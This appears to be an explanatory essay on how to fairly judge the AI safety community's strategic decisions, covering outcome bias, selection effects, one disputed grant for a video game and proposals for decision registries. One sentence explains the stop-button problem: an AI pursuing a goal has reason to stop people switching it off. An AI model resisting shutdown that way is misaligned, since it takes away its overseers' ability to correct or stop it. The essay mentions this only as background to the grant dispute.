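# Judging the AI safety community by all its strategic decisions, not only the famous ones

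## What are the AI safety community's strategic decisions, and who judges them?

The AI safety community is a loose network of people and organisations trying to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or because people lose control of it. Most accounts would include philanthropic funders, research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute, training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact, and safety staff inside AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The community is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 by a rough estimate, some 600 of them in technical research.

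These people often disagree, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, wanted this. Its two leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in its early years the funder backed many grantees who disagreed about both what the risks were and how to reduce them, and they count this as a merit. So "the community's judgement" is shorthand for many separate choices by people who often thought each other wrong.

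### What counts as a strategic decision

A strategic decision is a choice by a funder, an organisation or a leading figure about where money, people or influence should go, including a choice not to act.

Grants are the plainest case, and for every grant there are usually several refusals. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from one of the smaller funders, records a mid-2026 round in which a new programme, grantmaking.ai, divided $1 million among 33 projects and turned down the other 548 applications. Some refusals are partial. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger sum because MIRI's research approach did not convince it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made a year later. Funders also reverse decisions to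 give. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced days earlier, because of the recipient's public statements.

Founding or closing an organisation, taking a position on policy, and choosing what to publish and when are all strategic decisions. Coefficient Giving, for example, is sceptical of AI regulation that it does not expect to reduce the worst risks. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months because it feared misuse.

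Decisions not to act are the hardest to see, since nobody announces them and they don't appear in lists of grants. Occasionally a funder admits to one. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this was too slow. He blamed trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and admitted that the organisation had not adjusted fast enough as AI progress made such research more useful. He also thought it had probably been too slow to hire for information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. He said nobody there had clearly been responsible for the subject in recent years, although the organisation had seen its importance early.

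### The funders

Most of the money comes from a few sources. One is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The couple has given over $4 billion through it across all causes, according to its announcement of the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The figures below come from Manifund, and many are best guesses. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and the $1 billion listed for Coefficient Giving in 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general.

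| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tuna and Moskovitz's main adviser, now seeking other donors | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | no figure | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | no figure | $100M |
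| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from more than a dozen donors; works on Europe and Asia | no figure | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's grant rounds, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform launched in 2026 on which several funders share evaluators | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | no figure | $40M |
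| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation for academic science | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026 | $0 | 0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's fund for people and young organisations | no figure | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Open platform where individual "regrantors" make their own calls | $6M | 144 | $8M |
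| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |

The five funders with grants recorded for 2025 made about 510 that year. BlueDot alone had made more than 1,200 grants of around $7,000 each by the start of November 2026.

### The famous few and the rest

Arguments about whether the community has judged well seldom touch these grants. They turn on salient episodes, decisions that many people remember and discuss, usually because the result was dramatic. Four come up again and again:

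- In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board.
- In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic as a rival company with safety as its stated purpose.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
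- In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to the community, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within a week.

The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, backed small and speculative projects, many of them by individuals. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $42,000 each on average. Together they cost only slightly more than the one grant to OpenAI, and hardly any of them comes up in debates about the community's record.

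Selective attention is the habit of judging people by the decisions that come to mind instead of by all the decisions they made. Organizations can contribute to it too, by explaining some decisions more fully than others. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) opens by explaining that staff chose to write about the grant largely because of its size and unusual structure. That was a sensible use of their time, but it means that the fullest public reasoning tends to exist for decisions people would have noticed anyway.

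### Who does the judging

The people who judge the AI safety community's strategic decisions are mostly those who made them, and bystanders. Berger's remarks on slow spending, for example, are a funder's assessment of its own work. Bystanders write blog posts and forum comments, generally about something already famous. There is little professional outside evaluation. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluates grantmakers before recommending them, and it hoped to complete several such evaluations in global catastrophic risks in 2026. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, one of the eight funds and organisations it approached was available and ready, and that one works on nuclear weapons policy. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, but this will assess whether the fund is among the best places to give, not whether each decision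 was good.

Turnover makes these decisions even harder to judge. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers stepped back in August 2026, they did not pass its name to a new team. Their lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. Giving What We Can agreed that its earlier evaluation could not carry over. That seems right, but it leaves 820 grants without an institution whose reputation depends on how they turned out. Anyone who wants to learn from those grants has to follow the people who made them, several of whom planned to keep making grants part-time elsewhere.

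### Outcome bias

Whoever judges a decision will usually know how it turned out, and that knowledge itself distorts their judgment. Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments.

Baron and Hershey were careful about what would count as a bias, because using the outcome to judge a decision is often reasonable. If a judge does not know what the decider knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decider had reason to expect one. People can also learn about the odds from the results of a run of similar decisions. So Baron and Hershey gave their subjects all the relevant information the decider had, including the probabilities, and then added the result. With that information, the subjects should have judged the decision the same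 way whatever the result.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Subjects rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the success higher 44% of the time, the failure higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias in their ratings.

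The second experiment, with 41 subjects, confirmed the effect on a finer scale and tested a possible cause, that a death on the operating table makes the arguments against operating more vivid. The ratings supported this explanation when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient chose or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, so vividness explains at most part of the effect.

The third experiment matters most for refusals. Forty subjects rated people who chose between options such as a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. On a scale from 30 to −30, people who gambled and won scored 7.5 on average, and those who gambled and lost scored −6.5. Subjects also gave lower ratings to people who had declined the gamble when they learned that it would have paid off. Taking the sure $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3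 if it would have won. A funder who rejects a project can likewise expect to be judged more harshly if the project later thrives elsewhere.

In the fourth experiment, 29 subjects also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. The outcome affected these predictions too, even though Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. The fifth experiment used 111 students in Baron's own class on thinking and decision making. Each imagined another student choosing twice between an ordinary deck of cards, half red and half black, and a mystery deck with an unknown mix, with $20 for both of them whenever a red card came up. The subjects then said whether they would let this student choose for them again. Among those who saw the student choose the mystery deck first and then the ordinary one, 13 became more willing and one less willing after two wins,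 while three became more willing and 12 less willing after two losses. Yet the losing student had chosen better, because switching away from the mystery deck was the right move after it showed a black card, but not after it showed a red one.

These were small samples of students at one university, but the main finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) fixed their hypotheses in advance and gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in 1988. Most participants thought outcomes should count. The 44 who thought they shouldn't still showed the bias, although the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people.

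Nobody has run this experiment on AI safety grants, where the odds are harder to know. The subjects knew the operation killed 8% of patients, but no one in 2017 had a comparable number for a partnership with OpenAI. When the odds are unknown, a critic may be right to cite a bad result as evidence of bad judgement. But Baron and Hershey suspected that people who don't know the odds give the outcome even more weight than it deserves. Lucky decisions mostly escape review because, as Baron and Hershey also remarked, nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

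### Three questions people run together

People can judge a decision by asking whether it was sound when made, whether it turned out well, and whether events would have gone differently without it. The OpenAI grant shows how easily people debating a decision can shift from one question to another.

Whether the grant was sound depends on what Open Philanthropy knew in March 2017. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and it thought OpenAI fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A reader can judge that case without knowing what happened afterwards.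 Hoffman (2017) did so at the time, arguing in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was really getting the funder's endorsement.

Whether the decision turned out well depends on what became of OpenAI and on whether that made the world better. People disagree about the second question even when they agree on the facts.

Defenders and critics disagree about what difference the grant made. Defenders say that OpenAI would have raised its next funding and set up its commercial arm sooner without it. Critics reply that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms, and so might have moved more slowly. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the grant, and much of what a director does on a board stays confidential.

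Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its grant to OpenAI by asking whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These two questions can have opposite answers. OpenAI might have been a force for good without any help from the grant, or a harmful company that the grant made somewhat less harmful.

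The same confusion arises in judging individual programmes. A training programme may report that most of its graduates now work in AI safety. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of the difference the programme made unless someone knows how many would have got there anyway. Measuring that difference requires a comparison group, which rejected applicants can provide. Someone could start with the 548 applications that grantmaking.ai did not fund, checking which projects went ahead anyway and allowing for the fact that reviewers had presumably picked the more promising ones.

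## How does looking only at famous episodes distort the verdict?

People tend to remember a decision because of how it turned out, so the outcomes a critic wants to measure also affect which decisions the critic sees. The remembered decisions are therefore likely to differ from the rest, and judging a community by them can distort the verdict. Pollsters can question 1,000 voters out of millions and usually get close because the voters they question resemble the others.

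### Four hundred decisions

Suppose a community makes 400 strategic decisions over some years. Sixty turn out well, 40 turn out badly, and the other 300 have no result visible to outsiders. For example, a researcher writes something few people read, or a student takes a course and then goes into another field. Suppose also that people discuss half of the failures, 30% of the successes and 2% of the decisions with no visible result.

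| Result | All decisions | Share of all | Chance of discussion | Discussed | Share of discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 15% | 30% | 18 | 41% |
| None visible | 300 | 75% | 2% | 6 | 14% |
| Bad | 40 | 10% | 50% | 20 | 45% |

One in ten decisions in the full set goes wrong, but someone who knows only the 44 discussed ones will think that nearly half do. Successes outnumber failures by three to two in the full set, while the discussed decisions include 20 failures and 18 successes.

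Nobody in this example has lied, misremembered or judged a case unfairly, so the error is separate from outcome bias. The two can add up, because outcome bias makes critics too harsh on each failure, and selective attention makes failures too large a share of the cases they consider.

The distortion can also make the community look better than it is. If the community is good at publicity, people might discuss half of the successes and 30% of the failures. That would give 30 successes, 12 failures and the same six quiet decisions. Successes would then make up 63% of the discussed cases, against 15% of all cases. Failures would still look more common than they are, at 25%. Either way, people discuss almost none of the quiet decisions, and two people can argue for years, one citing the famous successes and the other the famous failures, without considering the quiet decisions that make up three-quarters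 of the record.

### Dividing by the chance of discussion

Someone who knew how likely each kind of decision was to be discussed could correct the distortion by dividing each count by that probability. The 18 successes become 60 (18 / 0.30), the 6 quiet decisions become 300 (6 / 0.02), and the 20 failures become 40 (20 / 0.50). Each quiet decision that is discussed represents itself and 49 others that were not. Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting and use it when they deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others.

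To recover the shares, a critic needs only the relative chances. The ratio of failures to successes among discussed cases equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two chances:

20/18 = (40/60) × (50%/30%)

If people discussed everything half as often, there would be 22 discussed cases instead of 44, but the shares would stay the same.

Survey designers know the chance of selecting each case because they set it, but nobody sets the chance that people will bring up a particular grant in an argument, and nobody has measured it for the AI safety community. Guessing doesn't work well either. Suppose a critic has the same 44 cases and guesses that people discuss 5% of quiet decisions. The estimate is then 120 quiet decisions and a failure rate of 18%. A guess of 1% gives 600 quiet decisions and a failure rate below 6%. Both guesses sound reasonable, and the 44 cases give no basis for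 choosing between them. To find the true chance, the critic would need a full list of decisions, including those nobody discussed. The critic could then sample from that list directly, without having to correct for fame.

Even with the correct chances of discussion, the estimate would be shaky because it depends on so few cases. Three quiet decisions could easily have come up by luck instead of six, and the estimate would then be 150 instead of 300. The method also can't count decisions that had no chance of being discussed, such as a choice not to act that nobody ever announced.

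### How selection creates false lessons

People also look to famous episodes for lessons about what kind of decision works, and here selection can reverse the truth.

Suppose that 40 of 100 bold decisions fail, and 10 of 100 cautious ones. If people discuss every decision that was bold or that failed, because those are the interesting ones, they will discuss all 100 bold decisions but only the 10 cautious ones that failed. Among the cases they know, 40% of the bold decisions and all of the cautious ones failed. Caution therefore looks much riskier, although bold decisions are four times as likely to fail.

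The reversal also appears under a less extreme rule. Suppose people discuss half of the bold successes, three-quarters of the bold failures, half of the cautious failures and 2% of the cautious successes. They then discuss 30 bold successes, 30 bold failures, five cautious failures and about two cautious successes. Among these cases, bold decisions seem to fail half the time and cautious ones about 70% of the time. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox. When either of two features is enough to make people notice a case, the cases they notice can show a link between the features that is absent or reversed in the full set.

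Something like this probably happens in debates about AI safety. The famous decisions to fund OpenAI, found Anthropic, call for a pause and dismiss Sam Altman were all bold. Cautious choices seldom come up unless they seem to have been mistakes, as when Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical research in 2024. Berger may well be right about that year. But anyone turning this into a general rule that funders should move faster would also have to count the times when a funder was right to wait or refuse, which hardly anyone writes about.

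### The $100,000 video game

The dispute over one grant by the Long-Term Future Fund shows how people argue from a single memorable case, and how much they can conclude from it. In July 2022 the fund granted $100,000 for a video game meant to explain the stop-button problem to the public and to people in science and engineering. It is hard to build an AI that will let people switch it off, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep them from pressing the button. It cannot reach the goal once it is off.

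*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's published account of its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists the game in one line of a long table. It includes longer write-ups, with the managers' reasons, for fifteen other grants.

Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched for the game almost two years after the grant. Nicolae started from EA Funds' *Grants Database*, a public list of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds, which held 1,591 entries by 2025. The only mention of the game Nicolae found online was on the funder's own page. The company behind the game, Lone Pine Games, had released one game, a city-building simulator, in 2020 and had since abandoned it.

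Nicolae also doubted that the game would have been worth the money even if it had been released, because popular videos had explained the problem clearly in 2017. Nicolae estimated that the same $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and described numerous other cases, "many even worse": creators who produced barely any content, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers who had published no papers.

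The post drew more than 60 comments. The fund manager who had evaluated the grant conceded that it was bad in retrospect, since the creator did not seem to have done very much with the money, and said they would probably not make it again. But the manager defended the original choice on the grounds that games seemed a promising way to explain safety ideas, most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing, and $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. Money was also unusually plentiful in the summer of 2022, some of it from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, and good projects were hard to find.

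Another person at the fund supplied some of the terms. The fund had not tied payments to milestones, though it probably would for a similar grant now. It believed the grantee had worked the promised hours.

One critic asked why it was so hard to say that the grant was a mistake when the fund made it, and not only in hindsight. The evaluator's remarks don't settle this, because someone who would not make a grant today may have learned that the project failed, or may have less money to give. Bergal and colleagues wrote that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and that 28% of its earlier grants that year would have missed the new standard. So a grant could fall below the later standard without having been unusual at the time. Still, one commenter guessed that the game fell short even of the standard the fund applied in 2022.

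The participants then discussed whether games can spread ideas about AI safety at all, and cited the one famous example, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that converts the world into paperclips. It drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager of the fund knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of it, and took this as evidence against educational games in general. The grant's evaluator knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game, and guessed that this alone would have been worth more than $100,000. Both were relying on the people they had talked to, and the evaluator acknowledged that measuring the game's effect would take a proper survey.

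### Was the grant typical?

Several commenters thought the example unfair. One, who wanted more reviews of past grants, called this one a bit cherry-picked. Another said it was easy to pick out joke projects, but didn't know whether they made up most of the fund's grants. Nicolae said the game was chosen so that the criticism would fall on a company and not an individual. That is a considerate way to choose, but it doesn't make the game typical of the fund's grants.

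This one case is enough to prove that the fund could make a grant nearly three times its average size, without setting milestones or publishing its reasons, and have nothing public to show for it almost two years later.

A single case found by searching can't show how often such cases happen. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. If each grant had a 1% chance of producing nothing, the chance of at least one such failure would be 96%. If the rate were 10%, at least one failure would be all but certain. A thorough critic would therefore very probably find a case like the video game at either rate, so finding one barely helps to tell which rate is right. A grant drawn at random would be far more informative, because it would be ten times as likely to be a failure at the higher rate.

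Nicolae's remark about numerous other cases could have mattered much more than the game, because a count of failures sets a minimum failure rate even when someone has gone looking for failures. One failed grant out of 327 means a rate of at least 0.3%, while 60 would have meant at least 18%. But the post neither said how many other cases there were nor listed them. One of the people running the fund thought these cases were the more important part of the criticism and asked Nicolae for any record of them, to compare with the grantees' own progress reports.

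The fund had also been selective. Bergal and colleagues highlighted three grants at the top of their account: $316,000 for the MATS training programme, $72,000 for a retreat for the winners of an AI safety research contest, and $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. These made up about 5% of the money. Manifund's list of its best grants is similarly selective. Even a highlighted success can be hard to classify. Zhang, who evaluated the Manifold grant, was unsure about it at first and later felt very good about it, but by June 2023 had become more confused about its value.

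Together, the critic's example and the fund's highlights cover four of the 327 grants. Outsiders could not have checked all of the others, because the fund left 52 grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, out of its account at their request and listed many more as anonymous.

The game also shows that "no visible result" is a loose category. The grant belonged there, as a line in a table with no scandal attached, until Nicolae looked for the game and the grant became a famous failure. Other quiet grants may be failures too, and some may be successes, such as a conversation that changed someone's career but left no public trace. The invented example treated the three results as fixed, but in practice the number of known failures depends partly on how hard people look.

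A different objection is that notoriety can itself do harm. One commenter wrote that the project read like a joke and would put off newcomers to effective altruism, the charitable movement that EA Funds is named after. Another worried about damage to fundraising for global health. A manager of the fund replied that they did not weigh appearances in this way in their own grantmaking. If such harm is real, it should count in judging this grant, but it doesn't show how many other grants failed.

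Concerns about reputation did eventually affect the fund's grants. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some of the grants the fund's lead was most excited about were unusual and created legal or reputational risks for the charity housing the fund, and over time the lead's choices came to reflect that charity's constraints. Heavy attention to a few embarrassing grants could also push other funders towards projects that are easy to defend.

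The game also doesn't show that the fund was a poor place to give, because a good fund can still make a bad $100,000 grant. The year before Nicolae's post, Giving What We Can had evaluated the fund as a whole and recommended it. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, listed the quality of the fund's applicants among the reasons and assigned the fund half the budget of a new fund for catastrophic risks.

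The most useful comment was a request for a "fair" sample of the fund's grants, meaning only that nobody should pick the cases to make the fund look good or bad. The commenter avoided the word "random" to leave open whether large grants should count for more. The weighting matters because the game accounted for 0.3% of the fund's grants but 0.8% of its money.

The same commenter separated two complaints that Nicolae had combined, that the game never appeared and that it would not have been worth $100,000 if it had. It is hard to predict whether a game will find an audience or a research project will produce a result. But the commenter argued that creators who are paid to make something should nearly always make it, so many missing products would point to poor vetting. The evaluator thought that early projects like this one normally produced nothing. They disagreed about how often such projects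 deliver something, which anyone could estimate by taking a fair sample of the fund's grants for games, videos and other content and counting how many did.

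## What would a full register of decisions contain, and does one exist?

Drawing a fair sample of decisions requires a full list of them, which statisticians call a sampling frame. A pollster who draws names at random from an electoral roll still can't pick a voter who is missing from it. The list also supplies the denominator for any failure rate.

The Long-Term Future Fund listed most of its grants, so someone could sample those now. To sample most of the community's other strategic decisions, someone would first have to list them.

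### Why the list is hard to write

Decisions have no natural unit. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it chose to support the organisation, to give an unusually large sum and to take a board seat. That could count as one decision or three. Suppose an organisation opens an office, hires nine people for it and closes it after a year, but all nine do well in other posts. The failure rate is one out of one if the whole venture counts as a single decision, and one out of ten if the opening and each hire count separately. Both counts are defensible, but a critic who picks the unit after seeing the results can get almost any rate.

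The rule for which decisions count must be set before anyone compiles the register. An organisation could, for example, record every choice that commits more than 5% of its yearly budget, starts or ends a programme, or changes its public position.

Many decisions are also private. MIRI made its research closed by default years ago because it feared that publishing would speed up progress towards superintelligent AI. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee said this policy was not the reason the institute doesn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. A commenter there suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give the hours spent, the type of project, whether it was still running and any later effect. A register could give the same details for confidential decisions.

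Refusals leave little public record. Bergal and colleagues listed about 275 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants but reported its refusals only through an acceptance rate of 37.4%. That rate implies roughly 550 refusals, twice the number of grants listed.

Inaction is even harder to record than a refusal, which at least has a date. The management theorist Russell Ackoff argued in *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking* (2006) that organisations usually decline because of something they failed to do. Kodak, for example, could have bought Xerox but didn't, and was later slow to develop digital photography. A company's accounts show the loss from a bad acquisition but not the loss from missing a good one, so managers who want to avoid blame are safest doing as little as possible. Ackoff offered no count to show that omissions do more damage, and his examples are themselves famous, but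 his point about accounts doesn't depend on them.

An organisation leaves too many things undone to list them all, so a register can include only the options that somebody considered. One workable rule would be to enter any option that someone proposed in writing or raised in a meeting. This would still miss some of the worst cases. By Berger's account, nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly responsible for information security, so perhaps nobody ever decided to leave it alone. A yearly entry on what the organisation had chosen not to pursue might have made someone consider it.

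### What an entry would contain

A decision registry is a dated list of decisions, with reasons and expected results, that people fill in as they decide. Ackoff proposed that organisations keep a similar record of every important decision, including decisions not to act. Each record would give the expected effects and when they should appear, the assumptions behind them, the information used, and who decided and how. Staff would then compare the record with what happened. They would also record any change of course in the same way, to learn how well they corrected mistakes.

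The example below adds the options considered, probabilities and a review date. The organisation, a small training programme, is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, entered on 2 March 2026 |
| Decider | The director, with four of five board members in favour |
| Decision | Do not open a second site in Singapore this year |
| Options considered | Open the site for $600,000; run a two-week pilot there for $60,000; stay with one site |
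| Reasons | Two of our five senior teachers are leaving, and few applicants from Asia met our standard last year |
| Assumptions | We can fill both teaching posts by September |
| Expected results | 70%: at least 15 of this year's 40 graduates work full-time on AI safety by 1 March 2027. 20%: another group opens a similar programme in Singapore by then |
| Review | 1 March 2027, led by the board member who voted against |
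| Public | Everything except the teachers' names |

Suppose another group opens a programme in Singapore that October and it thrives. Critics may call the opportunity obvious, and the director may remember it as unforeseeable. The entry shows that the director gave it a 20% chance, so it was a mild surprise. One result can't show whether 20% was a good estimate, but someone with dozens of entries could check whether events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

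The options a board considered matter as much as its forecast. A $60,000 pilot might have been a cheap way to test whether a Singapore site would work, but without a record of the options, an outsider would never have known that the board considered one. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the board should have rejected the full site but run the pilot.

Numbering entries consecutively makes it harder to drop an embarrassing one, because a deletion leaves a gap. Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones unchanged. If an organisation must keep an entry secret, it can still publish the entry's number, date and type so that outsiders can count it.

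A small example from *Our mistakes*, a page where the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists its errors, shows why the review date is useful. In April 2019 the charity removed a newsletter sign-up box from its homepage because it believed the box mostly attracted people who would not read much. Sign-ups fell by about 40%, as staff had known they would, but nobody checked the belief for about eight months. The charity restored the box after finding that people who had joined through it opened the emails about as often as other subscribers. The staff member involved later judged that he had been overconfident and should have analysed the data before or soon after removing the box. A review date one month after the change would have prompted the check much earlier.

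### What happened when heart trials had to register

Medicine offers some evidence that a record made in advance changes what people report. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry created under a 1997 US law, researchers state which outcomes they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after researchers began to register in advance. It covered large trials (more than $500,000 a year in direct costs) of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency.

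Kaplan and Irvin first had to build a sampling frame, which took some work even in medicine. They began with 4,089 yearly grant records. Almost half were repeat years of the same grant, and over a fifth covered single sites or other parts of a larger trial. They ended with 49 grants, which had paid for 55 separate trials. The institute also ran its own search, to catch trials that one search might miss.

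Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 2,000. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no clear effect.

None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, but all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin suspected that this mattered because researchers who measure many outcomes can report whichever came out well, unless they have named the main one beforehand. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome.

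The best support for this explanation is that 12 of the 25 registered trials in the later group showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one the researchers had declared. If the researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards, they could have reported a success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 included the two trials that succeeded on their declared measure. That is almost the same as the rate before 2000.

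Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. About the same share of trials used placebos before (60%) and after (64%), so a switch to comparing new treatments with effective drugs probably doesn't explain the drop. Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials in some way, but their influence should have produced more positive results. Nearly all of the trials tested treatments that others had already studied, so a shortage of promising new drugs probably doesn't explain the drop either.

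Unpublished failures don't explain the gap either. The searches found ten trials with no published results. Even if all ten were failures from the earlier period, that period's success rate would have been 17 out of 40, or 43%.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment is less likely to show an added benefit, and Kaplan and Irvin accepted that this could account for the trend. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while researchers had started most of the earlier ones themselves. Both changes came at about the same time as registration, so the study can't separate their effects from that of registration. Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall.

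Deaths offer a partial check because researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the 30 earlier trials found significantly fewer deaths among treated patients, and none of the 25 later ones did. If that drop is real, something besides the choice of outcome contributed to it. But the numbers are small, and 11 of the earlier trials either did not report deaths or were too small to detect a difference.

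Other very large trials also have low success rates. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covered 120 of them, and 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The later heart trials had a lower success rate than that, while the earlier ones had twice that rate, which makes it more plausible that the early record overstated how often such trials succeed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

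Registration can show which cases exist, and it can fix in advance what will count as success. Kaplan and Irvin's study is almost entirely evidence about the second effect, because researchers published nearly all of these large trials anyway. It gives little evidence about how much a full list of cases would correct the impression people get from the famous ones.

Still, the second problem is common in strategic decisions. A funder may pay for research that never appears, then value the grant for keeping a talented person in the field. An advocacy group may fail to get a law passed, then cite the publicity as a benefit. These benefits are sometimes real, and people could still claim them, but a register would let readers see that they were not what the decider had expected.

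A trial also has a control group, because researchers randomly assign patients to treatment or placebo and compare the outcomes. Nobody can make that comparison for an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, since we can't observe what would have happened without it. A registry of decisions can therefore show whether events matched expectations, but it usually can't show whether a decision caused them.

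The people making each decision would write their own tests, and they could make them easy. A forecast like "90% chance that we publish our report by June" would nearly always come true and reveal almost nothing about whether the report was worth writing. A registry would need someone other than the decision-maker to ask whether the expected result was the one that mattered.

Circumstances also change faster for an AI safety organisation than for a heart trial. A research group that drops its plan when a new model makes the work obsolete may be deciding well, but a reader who counts every unmet expectation as a failure would mark it down. Ackoff's rule that each change of course gets its own entry handles this reasonably well.

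Enforcement may be the largest difference. Soon after 2001, many major medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance, so researchers who wanted to publish in them had to register. AI safety organisations have no such gatekeeper. A funder could require its grantees to keep a register, but nobody, except perhaps their donors, could require the largest funders to keep one.

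Publicity could also make the entries less candid. The true reasons for a decision often include doubts about a named person or a guess at what a rival will do. If staff know that anyone can read an entry the next day, they will probably write down only the respectable reasons. Sealing each entry for a few years, but letting an outside reviewer read it, would preserve more of the truth.

### Does any organisation keep one?

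A search found no public decision log kept by an AI safety organisation, though some organisations may keep private ones. Several publish something that partly serves the same purpose. Open Philanthropy, for instance, compiled a list of its essays on how it chooses causes, what staff ask themselves before making a grant and why openness is hard for a foundation. The essays explain a method, but readers would still need the decisions to judge how well it worked.

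Pages listing an organisation's mistakes come closer to a full register. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* is one of the longest. The centre is not an AI safety organisation, but until 2020 it ran EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The centre warns that the list is incomplete. It mostly covers mistakes that affected outsiders, leaves out many inefficiencies and may lack errors from before current staff arrived. The centre last updated it in January 2024.

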